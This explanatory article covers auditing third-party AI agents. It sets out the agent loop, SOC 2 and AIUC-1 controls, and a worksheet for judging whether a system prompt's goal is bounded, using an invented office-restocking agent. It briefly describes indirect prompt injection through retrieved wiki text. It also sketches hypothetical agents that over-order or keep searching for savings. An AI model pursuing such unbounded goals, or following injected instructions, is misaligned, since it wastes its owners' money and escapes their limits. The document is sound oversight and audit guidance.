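# Auditing the system prompts, tool permissions and scaffold code of AI agents run by other companies

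## What an auditor reads and what a bounded goal is

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or placing an order, and ordinary code carries them out. The company that runs an agent often rents the model from another company and supplies the written instructions, the functions the model may use, the limits on time and spending, and the code that connects these parts. An outside auditor who reads this material may want to establish whether the agent's goal is bounded, meaning that the agent aims at a limited result, uses limited means and then stops.

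The deployer is the organisation that configures and runs the agent, and the model provider is the organisation that made the model. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, makes much the same distinction. In the paper, the model's developer broadly determines what the system can do, while the deployer writes the instructions, connects the model's output to tools and builds the interface. The paper also defines the user, who starts the agent and gives it a goal for that run. An agent that runs on a timer has no such user, and its goal comes mostly from the deployer's files. The roles can overlap. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI made the model and shares the deployer's role with the company that wrote the app.

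The auditor belongs to neither organisation and works from what the deployer hands over, much as accountants do in SOC 2, an established kind of audit of a service company's controls. A deployer that rents its model over the internet cannot hand over the model's parameters.

This arrangement is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An auditor needs the files because little about these agents' safety is public. The index, which drew on public material and correspondence with the developers, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. It also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, about which outsiders presumably know even less.

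### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the scaffold, the harness or the orchestration code, turns that text into actions by running a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its own in the documentation of its kit for building agents. The two accounts agree on the main steps:

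1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. This contains the system prompt (the standing instructions that the deployer places before every task), descriptions of the available tools, the task itself and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model. The model returns ordinary text, a request for one or more tool calls, or both. A request consists of the tool's name and the values to pass to it.
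3. The scaffold runs the tool, if the permission settings allow it, and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a response with no tool request in it, or until a limit in the code cuts the loop off.

Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in a program. The model first requests a command that runs the tests, and the scaffold returns output showing three failures. The model then requests the contents of two files. On the third pass, it requests an edit to one file and a second test run, and the tests pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix without requesting a tool, and the loop ends.

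The model can act on a database or a bank account only by emitting a request, which the scaffold either executes or does not. A rule in the scaffold can therefore stop an action whatever the model outputs. When Anthropic's scaffold denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Unless the deployer sets a limit, an agent's loop continues until the model produces output with no tool request. Anthropic considers this fine for well-scoped tasks but warns that the loop can run long on open-ended ones such as "improve this codebase". It recommends a spending cap as a default for agents in production.

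Limits on the loop are usually set in turns, but "turn" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as one turn. Bolin counts everything from a user's message to the agent's answer as one turn, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in that span. A cap of 40 turns is therefore fairly tight under Anthropic's definition but barely restricts the agent under Bolin's.

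### The files

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which describes a program that scans agent code for security flaws, argues that many security failures come from the software around the model, such as the tool code and deployment configuration. This software is also what a deployer can show an auditor. It comes in roughly four kinds of file.

Prompts are the easiest material for an auditor to read. They include the system prompt, the instructions for any secondary agents, and templates with gaps that the scaffold fills in while the agent runs. The prompt that reaches the model is rarely stored in one place. Codex, the agent Bolin describes, takes its main instructions from a file named in a configuration setting, or uses the instructions that ship with the software if that setting doesn't exist. It then adds a description of file permissions, further instructions from several sources,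 and details of the computer it is running on.

A tool definition gives the name, plain-language description and parameters of a tool the model may request. Codex's tool for running commands, for instance, has parameters for the command, the working directory and a time limit. An auditor needs both the definition and the code that runs when the model requests the tool, because a limit may appear in the description but not in the code, or the reverse. The unit to examine is the tool grant, which is the function together with the credentials and limits under which the call runs.

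Permission and limit settings determine which calls go ahead automatically, which need a person's approval and which the scaffold blocks. They also cap turns and spending. Some deployers keep these settings in a configuration file, while others scatter them through the code.

The orchestration code runs the loop, builds the prompts, starts secondary agents and determines what happens after an error. It also contains connections that don't appear in any prompt. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for mapping agent programs from their source code, gives an example with two agents. The first can search the web but has no email tool. The code lets it hand its work to the second, which can send email. Someone who read only the first agent's prompt and tools would wrongly conclude that a request to it could never lead to an email.

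Reading all this without running the agent is static review.

### What makes a goal bounded

A goal is bounded if a limited result satisfies it and the agent pursues it with limited resources, then stops. For example, "Bring the stock of printer paper up to 20 boxes by Friday for no more than $300" is bounded. "Save as much as possible on office supplies" is unbounded because more effort might always find a larger saving.

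Some goals look bounded because they have a clear end state, but they don't limit how much effort an agent puts into reaching it. One example is an instruction to make sure that the paper is in stock. An agent that tries to make the probability of this as high as it can might count the boxes, count them again in case the first count was wrong, and then order spare boxes in case the second count was wrong too. Each step adds a little certainty, and there is always another step it could take.

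The underlying distinction is between maximising and satisficing. A maximiser looks for the best option available. A satisficer, from a term coined by the economist Herbert Simon, decides how good an option ought to be, takes the first one that meets that level, and stops searching. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon was describing people in firms, who cannot know every alternative or calculate every consequence. He noted that the level tends to rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, and treats budgets, delegation and the decision to stop as ways of allocating limited resources to a goal. However, limiting an agent's resources does not limit its goal, since it can still maximise within a small budget. A satisficing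 agent can also use extravagant means, because ordering ten times the necessary paper still meets the level.

"The agent's goal is bounded" is therefore too coarse a statement to audit. It breaks down into four claims that an auditor can test separately:

1. The stated goal is limited. The stated goal is the one written in the prompts and code, and the test is whether some limited result would satisfy it.
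2. The agent's authority is limited. Its tools, and the credentials and restrictions attached to them, leave only a restricted set of actions open to it.
3. The agent's running time and spending are limited. Each run comes to an end, and there is a ceiling on what all the runs cost together.
4. The operative goal is limited. The operative goal is the one that in fact guides the model's behaviour, and it may differ from the stated one.

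Any of these can be true while another is false. A deployer could instruct an agent to buy a single box of paper but give it a payment card with no limit, or tell it to find every possible saving but only let it read a price list. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, makes a related distinction between an agent's authority, which depends on its tools and permissions, and its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. It also advises deployers to block a tool outright where they can, rather than rely on a prompt telling the agent not to use it. An auditor who treats the first claim as proof of the second makes the mistake this advice is meant to prevent.

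The files are direct evidence about the first three claims, because the stated goal is text, and settings and code determine the agent's authority and its limits on time and money. Any of the three may still be hard to establish. The files are only indirect evidence about the fourth claim, because the model's behaviour also depends on its training, which the deployer's files do not contain.

Wang and colleagues run into the same limit in their two-agent example. Their analysis can map the paths that the program permits, but it cannot determine whether the first agent will search the web or hand over to the second, or whether the second will then send an email. An auditor can learn from such a map and the prompts what the agent could do and what the deployer instructed it to do, but has to infer what it will tend to do. An instruction to stop at a target is some evidence that the model will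 stop there, since providers train their models to follow instructions, but a model can misread an instruction or depart from it.

None of this requires a view about whether a model wants anything. Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing intentions to the software. "Operative goal" can likewise be shorthand for the kind of outcome the model's behaviour tends towards across many situations.

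### The restocking agent

The following agent is invented. A company uses it to keep its offices supplied and rents the model from an outside provider. Stock control is a convenient example because a reorder level, the count at which a firm buys more of an item, is the kind of threshold Simon had in mind. Errors are also realistic here. IMDA mentions a case in which a model makes up an inventory figure and later steps order far too much or far too little stock.

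| Part of the agent | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Keep 40 office items above their reorder levels "at the lowest possible cost"; do not spend over $20,000 a month |
| Tools | read_inventory, search_suppliers, place_order, send_email, run_python |
| Code of place_order | Refuses any order above $2,000 |
| Turn limit | At most 40 turns in a run |
| Scheduler | Starts a run every hour |
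| Sub-agent | Negotiates with suppliers; holds send_email and run_python |
| Retrieved text | Supplier notes, which the scaffold copies from the company wiki into the prompt |
| Choice of prompt | An environment variable selects one of two prompt files |

A run is one execution of the agent from start to stop. The 40 turns are turns in Anthropic's sense, meaning single passes through the loop. The run_python tool executes code that the model writes. The sub-agent is a second agent that the first one can start, and it has its own instructions and tools. The supplier notes are a possible route for indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material the agent retrieves. An environment variable is a named setting that a program receives from the computer it runs on. Its value is usually set outside the code, so the same code can behave differently on two machines.

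A run is short when nothing unusual happens. The scheduler starts the scaffold, which checks the environment variable, loads one of the prompt files, copies in the supplier notes and sends the whole text to the model. The model calls read_inventory, and the scaffold returns the stock counts. If printer paper has fallen below its reorder level, the model calls search_suppliers and, on the next turn, place_order with a supplier and a quantity. The code of place_order compares the total with $2,000 and submits the order. The model's fourth response reports the purchase in a line of text and contains no tool call, so the run ends with 36 turns unused. The scheduler starts another run an hour later.

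## How software compliance audits work, and what they test in AI agents

Accountants already examine software companies on behalf of those companies' customers, and an auditor of AI agents can borrow much of their procedure. The best-known examination is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) maintains. A payroll or cloud storage company hires a licensed accounting firm to examine its safeguards, then gives the firm's report to customers, since it would be impractical for every customer to inspect the company. According to *A new frontier* in the Journal of Accountancy, audits of AI systems are likely to resemble these examinations in some respects.

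SOC 2 examinations cover services that one company provides to another, so they would not normally include an agent that buys office supplies for its owner. The examples below assume that the restocking agent's owner requests a similar examination anyway.

### From management's description to the auditor's opinion

The company's managers write the first document, which describes the service, the commitments the company has made to customers, the software, people, procedures and data behind the service, and the controls. A control is a procedure or mechanism meant to limit a stated risk, such as the code in place_order that refuses any order above $2,000. The managers also sign an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are good enough to meet the commitments. The auditor then gathers evidence and decides whether it supports the assertion.

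The company therefore has a large say in what the auditor looks at, because its managers decide which parts of the system the description covers. The AICPA publishes description criteria, which list what a description must contain, and the auditor compares the description with the actual system. But if the managers described the restocking agent without its negotiating sub-agent, the auditor would have to discover the sub-agent without help from the description.

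OneMeta, a software company, has put a complete audit report online, and its layout is typical. It starts with the auditor's report, followed by the company's description of its system, about 50 pages on the security criteria, and finally the managers' responses to the faults the auditor found.

The auditor judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, a list of requirements that the AICPA groups into security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every examination includes security, which has 33 criteria. One requires the company to authorise, test and approve software changes before they go live. The company largely chooses which other categories to include, though KSM's *What's New With SOC 2* notes that the auditor must make sure the report accurately discloses the company's commitments to customers.

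Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which are detailed suggestions about what good controls look like. Companies do not have to address every one. As Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains, the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

Auditors test a control in four ways. Inquiry means asking the people responsible, for instance asking an engineer what happens to an order of $2,500. Observation means watching the engineer submit such an order in a test environment. Inspection means examining documents and records, here the code of place_order and the log of rejected orders. Re-performance means carrying out the control independently, for example by applying the $2,000 rule to last month's orders and comparing the results with the log. Inquiry is the weakest because an engineer can be sincerely wrong, and auditors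 don't accept it on its own.

When people carry out a control many times, such as approving changes to a prompt file, the auditor tests a sample. The auditor must first check that the list of changes is complete, because a change missing from the list can't be sampled. A control that consists of ordinary code may need only one test, provided the company can show that nobody has altered the code in the meantime. If place_order rejects one order of $2,500, the same code will reject the next one.

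This shortcut does not work for a language model, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Auditors need many runs to tell whether the model reliably follows an instruction, and their usual samples, often a few dozen items, are small for this. If an agent disobeys an instruction in 11% of its runs, a random sample of 25 runs will still contain no failures about one time in twenty. The restocking agent starts roughly 2,200 runs in three months, so an auditor could miss more than 200 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

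When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception. A few exceptions don't necessarily change the overall opinion if they are minor or if another control covers the same risk. The company's managers can respond in writing, as OneMeta's did, but auditors generally give no opinion on those responses, so a promise to fix a fault is not evidence that the company has fixed it.

The auditor can reach four kinds of opinion:

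| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | How it might arise for the restocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports the managers' assertion in all material respects | The order cap and the other controls worked whenever the auditor tested them |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, or a material gap in the evidence, but only in part of the system | The order cap worked, but nobody recorded who approved changes to the prompt files |
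| Adverse | The problems are material and widespread | Any employee could change the prompts, caps and credentials without approval |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the possible problems are widespread | The company withheld the orchestration code and the logs |

A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses. A company with an adverse opinion also has a SOC 2 report, so a customer learns very little by only asking whether a supplier "has SOC 2". The customer needs to read the opinion, the scope and the exceptions.

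A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often between three months and a year. OneMeta's report covers August to October 2024.

The difference between Type 1 and Type 2 reports matters more for agents than for most software, because a deployer can rewrite a prompt in a minute and a provider can sometimes update a model without changing its name. A Type 1 report could establish that the restocking agent's order cap was sound on 1 March, but it would be no evidence of what happened after someone raised the cap on 2 March. A Type 2 report is much better evidence, although it too goes out of date once the period it covers ends.

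### Parts of the system outside the report

Most software companies depend on suppliers. If a company needs a supplier's controls to meet its own commitments, SOC 2 treats the supplier as a subservice organisation and offers two ways to handle it. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the supplier's relevant controls. Under the more common carve-out method, the report names the supplier's service and lists the controls the company expects the supplier to have, but the auditor does not test those controls and tests only how the company monitors the supplier.

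For an agent, the model provider is the obvious candidate for a carve-out. A customer can ask for the provider's own SOC 2 report, but that report typically covers matters such as who can access customers' data and how the provider responds to a breach. It will not describe how the model behaves inside someone else's scaffold. The deployer's report can leave out the model because the provider is responsible for it, and the provider's report leaves out the agent because the deployer built it. Both reports may therefore be accurate and still contain nothing about the agent's operative goal.

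Other controls are the customer's responsibility. If the company sold its restocking agent as a service, it might rely on each customer to decide who may approve large orders and to cancel the accounts of employees who leave. The report lists these controls, but the auditor does not test whether any customer has them. A customer who doesn't read the list may assume that someone else is checking the approvals.

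### What carries over to agents

Several parts of SOC 2 apply to AI agents with little change. Its access control criteria cover who can reach a system and what they can do there, and an auditor can ask the same questions about an agent's tools and credentials. For example, an auditor can ask whether a sub-agent that negotiates with suppliers needs the run_python tool, and who can change the payment details that place_order uses.

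Change management rules also apply to agents. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes points of focus from 2022 under which no one should approve or test their own work. For an agent, this should include changes to prompts. Replacing "at the lowest possible cost" with "from the approved supplier" would change the restocking agent's behaviour more than most code edits would, yet a company might well let one person edit the prompt alone because it treats the file as text rather than code. The 2022 points of focus also include accurate data flow diagrams. A diagram of the restocking agent would show that text from the company wiki enters the prompt, which is easy to miss in a list of files. Wolf & Company describes the 2022 additions as requirements, but according to Baker Tilly, companies can meet the criteria without addressing every point of focus,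 so an auditor can't assume that such a diagram exists.

The most useful practice to borrow from accountants may be requiring evidence that a control works in operation. An accountant doesn't accept a written policy as proof that people follow it. Similarly, a spending limit in a configuration file is only evidence of how the agent was designed, so the auditor still has to find records of the limit blocking spending, or trigger it in a test.

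Software compliance audits provide no standard for judging an agent's goal. The auditor tests whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company will meet its own commitments. The category closest to an agent's goal is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised in light of objectives the company sets for itself. If the company has promised to buy supplies at the lowest possible cost, an agent that searches endlessly for a cheaper box of paper is doing what the company promised. An auditor might use the criteria to find a fault in the search, but they don't define how much searching is enough or test whether a limited result could satisfy the goal.

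Schellman, an accounting firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, acknowledges that the SOC 2 criteria were not designed to fully cover AI-specific risks. The AICPA is revising them. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the October 2026 draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some, and adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and the risks of automated decision-making. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies can adopt them earlier.

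Some of the topics on Umesh's list would help with the restocking agent. Its supplier notes create a risk of prompt manipulation, which the list covers, and a point of focus on automated decisions would give an auditor a reason to look at orders that no person approves. But none of the topics covers how ambitious a system's goal is. And if the AICPA keeps its present approach to points of focus, a company could meet the criteria without addressing every new one.

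A second draft followed in November. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the draft would update the criteria for how a company describes its information system. This could matter if companies had to state what their agents are for, because the auditor would then compare that statement with the prompts. But description criteria govern disclosure, so a company that accurately described an agent's unbounded goal would still satisfy them.

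### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

A newer standard, AIUC-1, deals with agents directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*), and Sigman summarises what each domain covers (*What is AIUC-1*, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit against the standard.

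| Domain | Main subjects, according to Sigman |
|---|---|
| Data & Privacy | Customer data policies, access controls, leaks and unauthorised training on data |
| Security | Adversarial testing, monitoring, and protection against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) |
| Safety | Outside testing, monitoring and human review of harmful outputs |
| Reliability | False statements that the model makes up, and unauthorised tool calls |
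| Accountability | Named owners, formal approvals, plans for AI failures and checks on vendors |
| Society | Protection against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security |

The requirements on tools bear most directly on boundedness. Aguardic, a vendor that publishes a guide to the standard, lists four mandatory requirements under reliability. Two concern made-up statements, and the other two require the company to restrict unsafe tool calls and to have a third party test the agent's tool calls. A separate control, in the wording reproduced by LatticeFlow AI, restricts an agent's access and actions to those consistent with its "operational context and declared objectives".

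That control goes further than anything in the current SOC 2 criteria, because it connects what an agent may do with what it is for. An auditor could reasonably use it to object to the sub-agent's run_python tool, since negotiating a price doesn't obviously require writing and running programs. However, the company still declares the objectives, and a broad objective such as "the lowest possible cost" is consistent with a great many actions. An auditor could use the control to show that the agent has too much authority for its stated goal, but not that the goal itself is too broad.

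AIUC runs the technical tests for certification, while an accredited firm audits the company's policies and operational controls. BSI, a British standards and certification company, performs these audits and describes them in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. According to Sigman, the company seeking certification and its assessors first decide which agents to cover. AIUC then looks for gaps and helps the company close them. Next, it tests the agent against realistic attacks and checks for other failures, including unsafe tool calls. Finally, the accredited firm audits the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

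The technical tests are the main advance on SOC 2 because they examine what the agent does, including behaviour that comes from the model, which a carve-out would exclude. But they target particular failures, and an agent can put far too much effort into a limited task without committing any of them. If the restocking agent used all 40 of its turns comparing suppliers to save a dollar, it would have made no unsafe call and produced no harmful output.

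AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit takes place once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that contributed to the standard, describes the quarterly tests as red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. This schedule suits software that changes so often. But Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

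Zeltser also questions the audit's scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A certificate for the restocking agent might therefore leave out its sub-agent. Zeltser advises checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and being suspicious of a scope that just reads "the agent".

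In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes as an assurance certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is being piloted and that the partners expect a full launch in early 2027. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 has long been used to test controls over a period, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent itself. But each starts from the company's own commitments or objectives, so combining them does not by itself test whether those objectives are bounded.

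### What gives an auditor access

All of these methods require the auditor to see the files, and public documents are a poor substitute. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 23 of the 30 agents had no public information about third-party testing. Auditors usually get access to a prompt file or a tool's code through a contract, a certification or a legal duty.

A contract is the most flexible of these. A customer can insist on a clause that lets it, or an auditor it chooses, inspect the agent's prompts, code and logs. Large customers are more likely to get such a clause than small ones. It's best to ask before signing, because the deployer has little reason to open its files afterwards. One checklist in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* begins with whether the customer's procurement policies and contracts state audit requirements for vendors. Later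 items cover how responsibilities are divided between the customer and the cloud provider, where AI data is stored, and whether the customer reviews its policies at least once a year.

Under the same checklist, auditors examine how the customer monitors its employees' use of AI tools, for example through usage logs. That makes sense for a chatbot, which does nothing until an employee types. But the restocking agent starts itself every hour, so a log of what employees typed would be nearly empty. An auditor of an agent needs records of the agent's own tool calls, and the contract should therefore mention them.

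A company seeking certification opens its files voluntarily because it wants something to show customers. This probably gives auditors more access than any other current route. But the company can narrow the audit's scope, or stop the audit if it goes badly, and the public may never learn that it began.

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of a law that compels disclosure. Under the Act, a company that builds an agent around a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is usually the "provider" of that AI system, even though it did not make the model. If the system counts as high-risk, the provider must write technical documentation, keep it for ten years and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation must include what the system is designed to optimise for. This requirement comes closer to covering an agent's stated goal than anything in SOC 2 or AIUC-1,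 but it only makes the provider disclose the goal, not limit it.

Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Makers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since 2 August 2025, including telling companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Makers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

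For most agents, this is little help to a private auditor. Only public authorities have the right to demand the documents, and an agent that orders printer paper would almost certainly not count as high-risk. The rules about general-purpose models could still help indirectly, since the deployer can show the auditor the information it received from the model provider. An outside auditor can examine the prompts, tools and code of an ordinary business agent only if the deployer consents, either in a contract or to obtain a certificate.

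### Auditors paid by the company they audit

In both SOC 2 and AIUC-1, the company being audited wants a good result, chooses the auditor, and usually pays for the work. An accounting firm that asks awkward questions may therefore lose the client to a less demanding one.

In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of helping clients obtain reports without genuine audits. The writer had a leaked set of 494 SOC 2 reports and claimed that 493 of them were nearly identical. The writer also alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. Delve denied the accusations, saying that its software helps companies organise their evidence, that its templates are normal in the industry, and that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports. Y Combinator, which had invested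 in Delve, parted ways with it in April, but that was a business decision and not an official finding.

Much of the shared wording is innocent, because every SOC 2 report on security covers the same 33 criteria and many small software companies run on the same few cloud services. But templates cannot explain identical sample sizes or test results at companies with different systems. If Delve's account is correct, the accounting firms that signed the reports, rather than Delve, have to explain why the reports look so alike.

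The AICPA was concerned about quick reports before the accusations. Its journal ran an article in February 2026 about promises of "fast and easy" examinations, and a Journal of Accountancy (2026) podcast covered the subject again in April. The AICPA has since increased its scrutiny through peer review, the system in which accounting firms inspect one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the changes without naming Delve. An alert in May told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and check them for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and testing procedures.

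If the comparison shows that a firm has not adapted its work to each client, the reviewers will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that they fall materially short of professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality management or let an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA also planned to have its staff contact the leaders of upcoming reviews from 1 June 2026. These consequences fall on the accounting firm, and they may come long after customers have relied on the report.

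AIUC-1 has a more complicated conflict of interest. According to Zeltser, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings came out too high. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance counteracts this pressure, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes damage. This is a serious argument, since an accounting firm has no comparable stake in its clients' later conduct. But it applies only to harms the policies cover, and an agent that wastes its owner's money on needless purchases might never produce a claim. Insurance also doesn't remove the conflict that arises because, by Sigman's account, AIUC helps a company fix its gaps and then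 tests the result, so it is partly testing its own advice.

An audit can be useful even when the audited company pays for it. Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and licences, legal liability and peer review give accountants reasons to be honest. But a reader of a report on an agent should check for signs that the auditor examined that particular agent. A record that the auditor submitted an order for $2,001 and that place_order refused it is evidence that the auditor tested the agent's tools, whereas "the company restricts tool access according to the principle of least privilege" could appear in any report.

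## Reading the system prompt

SOC 2 and AIUC-1 contain no test for whether a goal is bounded, so the auditor has to supply one. The system prompt is the natural place to apply it, because the deployer usually writes most of the agent's stated goal there. Two people who read the same prompt casually may disagree about what the agent is supposed to achieve, but a fixed set of questions makes the reading repeatable.

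### Eight questions for each instruction

The auditor splits the prompt into separate instructions, copies each one word for word into a worksheet, and answers eight questions about it.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What is the verb? | "Keep", "reach" and "buy" can describe limited results. "Maximise", "minimise" and "improve" usually can't |
| What is the target quantity? | The thing the agent should change or hold steady, such as boxes in stock or dollars spent |
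| What is the end state? | The condition that satisfies the instruction |
| Is there a time limit? | A deadline, or the period over which the instruction applies |
| Is there a resource limit? | The money, searches, messages or turns the agent may use |
| Is there a tie-breaker? | How to choose between options that are all good enough |
| What happens when the agent finishes? | Whether it should stop, report or look for more work |
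| When should it ask a person? | The situations that call for a human decision, and whom to contact |

Where the prompt has no answer, the auditor writes "none", even if the deployer's intent seems obvious. The model receives only the text and may fill the gap differently.

The system prompt from Anthropic's 2025 *Project Vend* makes a good practice text. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small store in Anthropic's office. The agent's task was to generate profits, which has no end state even though the prompt doesn't use the word "maximise". The prompt also included a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, but this doesn't forbid any particular purchase. According to the passage on order sizes quoted in Willison's post *Project Vend*, the inventory held about 30 of each product, and the agent was not to make orders "excessively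 larger than this". Presumably 35 cans would be fine and 300 wouldn't, but two auditors could easily disagree about 60, so the worksheet entry for the resource limit should be "vague".

It helps to have two people fill in the worksheet separately. If they interpret a sentence differently, a model might also interpret it in more than one way. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a literature review, used a similar procedure to extract information from papers. Two annotators each tried the extraction form on ten papers and agreed on definitions before dividing up the rest.

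### The restocking prompt

The restocking agent's prompt contains three instructions: keep 40 office items above their reorder levels, do so "at the lowest possible cost", and do not spend over $20,000 a month.

| | Keep items above reorder levels | Lowest possible cost | Not over $20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Keep | Minimise (implied) | Do not exceed |
| Target quantity | Stock of each item | Cost, undefined | Monthly spending |
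| End state | Every count above its level | None | Not needed, since this is a limit |
| Time limit | None | None | One month, repeating |
| Resource limit | None of its own | None | $20,000 |
| Tie-breaker | Cost, perhaps | None | None |
| When finished | None | None | None |
| When to ask a person | None | None | None |

"Above their reorder levels" is a limited target, because a finite purchase satisfies it, but it has two gaps. It sets no upper level, so 4,000 boxes of paper satisfy the instruction as well as 40 do. It also doesn't account for goods already on their way. Suppose paper takes two days to arrive, read_inventory counts only the boxes on the shelf, and each run orders $400 of paper when the shelf is low. The scheduler starts 48 runs before the first delivery arrives, and together they order $19,200 of paper. Every order is well under the $2,000 cap in place_order, and the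 total is within the monthly limit.

"At the lowest possible cost" is open-ended. A charitable reader might take it to mean that the agent should pick the cheapest of the suppliers it happens to find, but it could also mean that the agent should keep searching for a cheaper one. If prices for a box of paper are spread evenly between $30 and $50, the expected lowest price among *n* independent quotes is 30 + 20/(*n* + 1) dollars. That is $40 for one quote, $35 for three, $32 for nine and $31 for nineteen. A twentieth quote would save about another five cents on average. The expected saving shrinks with each quote but never reaches zero, so the instruction gives the agent no point at which to stop searching.

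The prompt doesn't define "cost" either. The word could mean the price per box, the price including delivery, or the company's spending over a year. An agent that assumes it means annual spending might buy in bulk, which the lack of an upper level would allow.

### A version with both parts limited

The deployer could rewrite the prompt as follows:

> Check the 40 items on the attached list once. For each item, add the stock on the shelf to the quantity already on order. If the total is at or below the reorder level, order just enough to reach the item's target level. Request prices from at most three approved suppliers, and buy from the cheapest one that can deliver within five working days. If prices are equal, choose the faster delivery. Do not spend more than $20,000 in a calendar month. If an order would exceed this limit, no supplier qualifies, or a stock count looks wrong, email the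 office manager instead of ordering that item. After checking every item, list the orders you placed and stop. Do not look for further savings.

The stock target now has an upper limit. The price instruction still includes "the cheapest", but it applies to a list of three, so the agent can finish the comparison. On the figures above, the company would expect to pay about $3 more per box than if the agent collected nine quotes. The deployer decides whether that extra cost is worth it, and the auditor only needs to check that someone has decided.

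The auditor should also check that the model receives all the information the prompt relies on. The new version depends on target levels, outstanding orders, a list of approved suppliers and the month's spending so far. Each run starts afresh, so a model that receives no running total can't reliably keep to a monthly limit, however clearly the deployer words it. The old prompt had this defect as well. The deployer also needs to enforce the limit in code.

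The same worksheet has to cover the agent's other instructions. The restocking agent has two prompt files and a sub-agent with its own instructions. If the sub-agent's prompt includes "get the best price you can", the system still contains the open-ended aim that the deployer removed from the main prompt.

### What the text is evidence of

A system prompt is good evidence of what the deployer wanted, or at least of what it was willing to deploy, including any open-ended goals the deployer states outright. If the instruction is "maximise revenue", an auditor can tell without testing the model that the stated goal is unbounded.

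A system prompt is much weaker evidence of what the model will do than of what the deployer intends. If the prompt states an unbounded goal, the auditor also has reason to worry about the goal the model actually pursues, whereas a bounded prompt shows only that the stated goal is bounded. The prompt may not reflect the deployer's intent either, since people copy prompts from templates and leave old sentences in place. The auditor should ask who wrote an unusual instruction and why.

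### A maximising prompt and what followed

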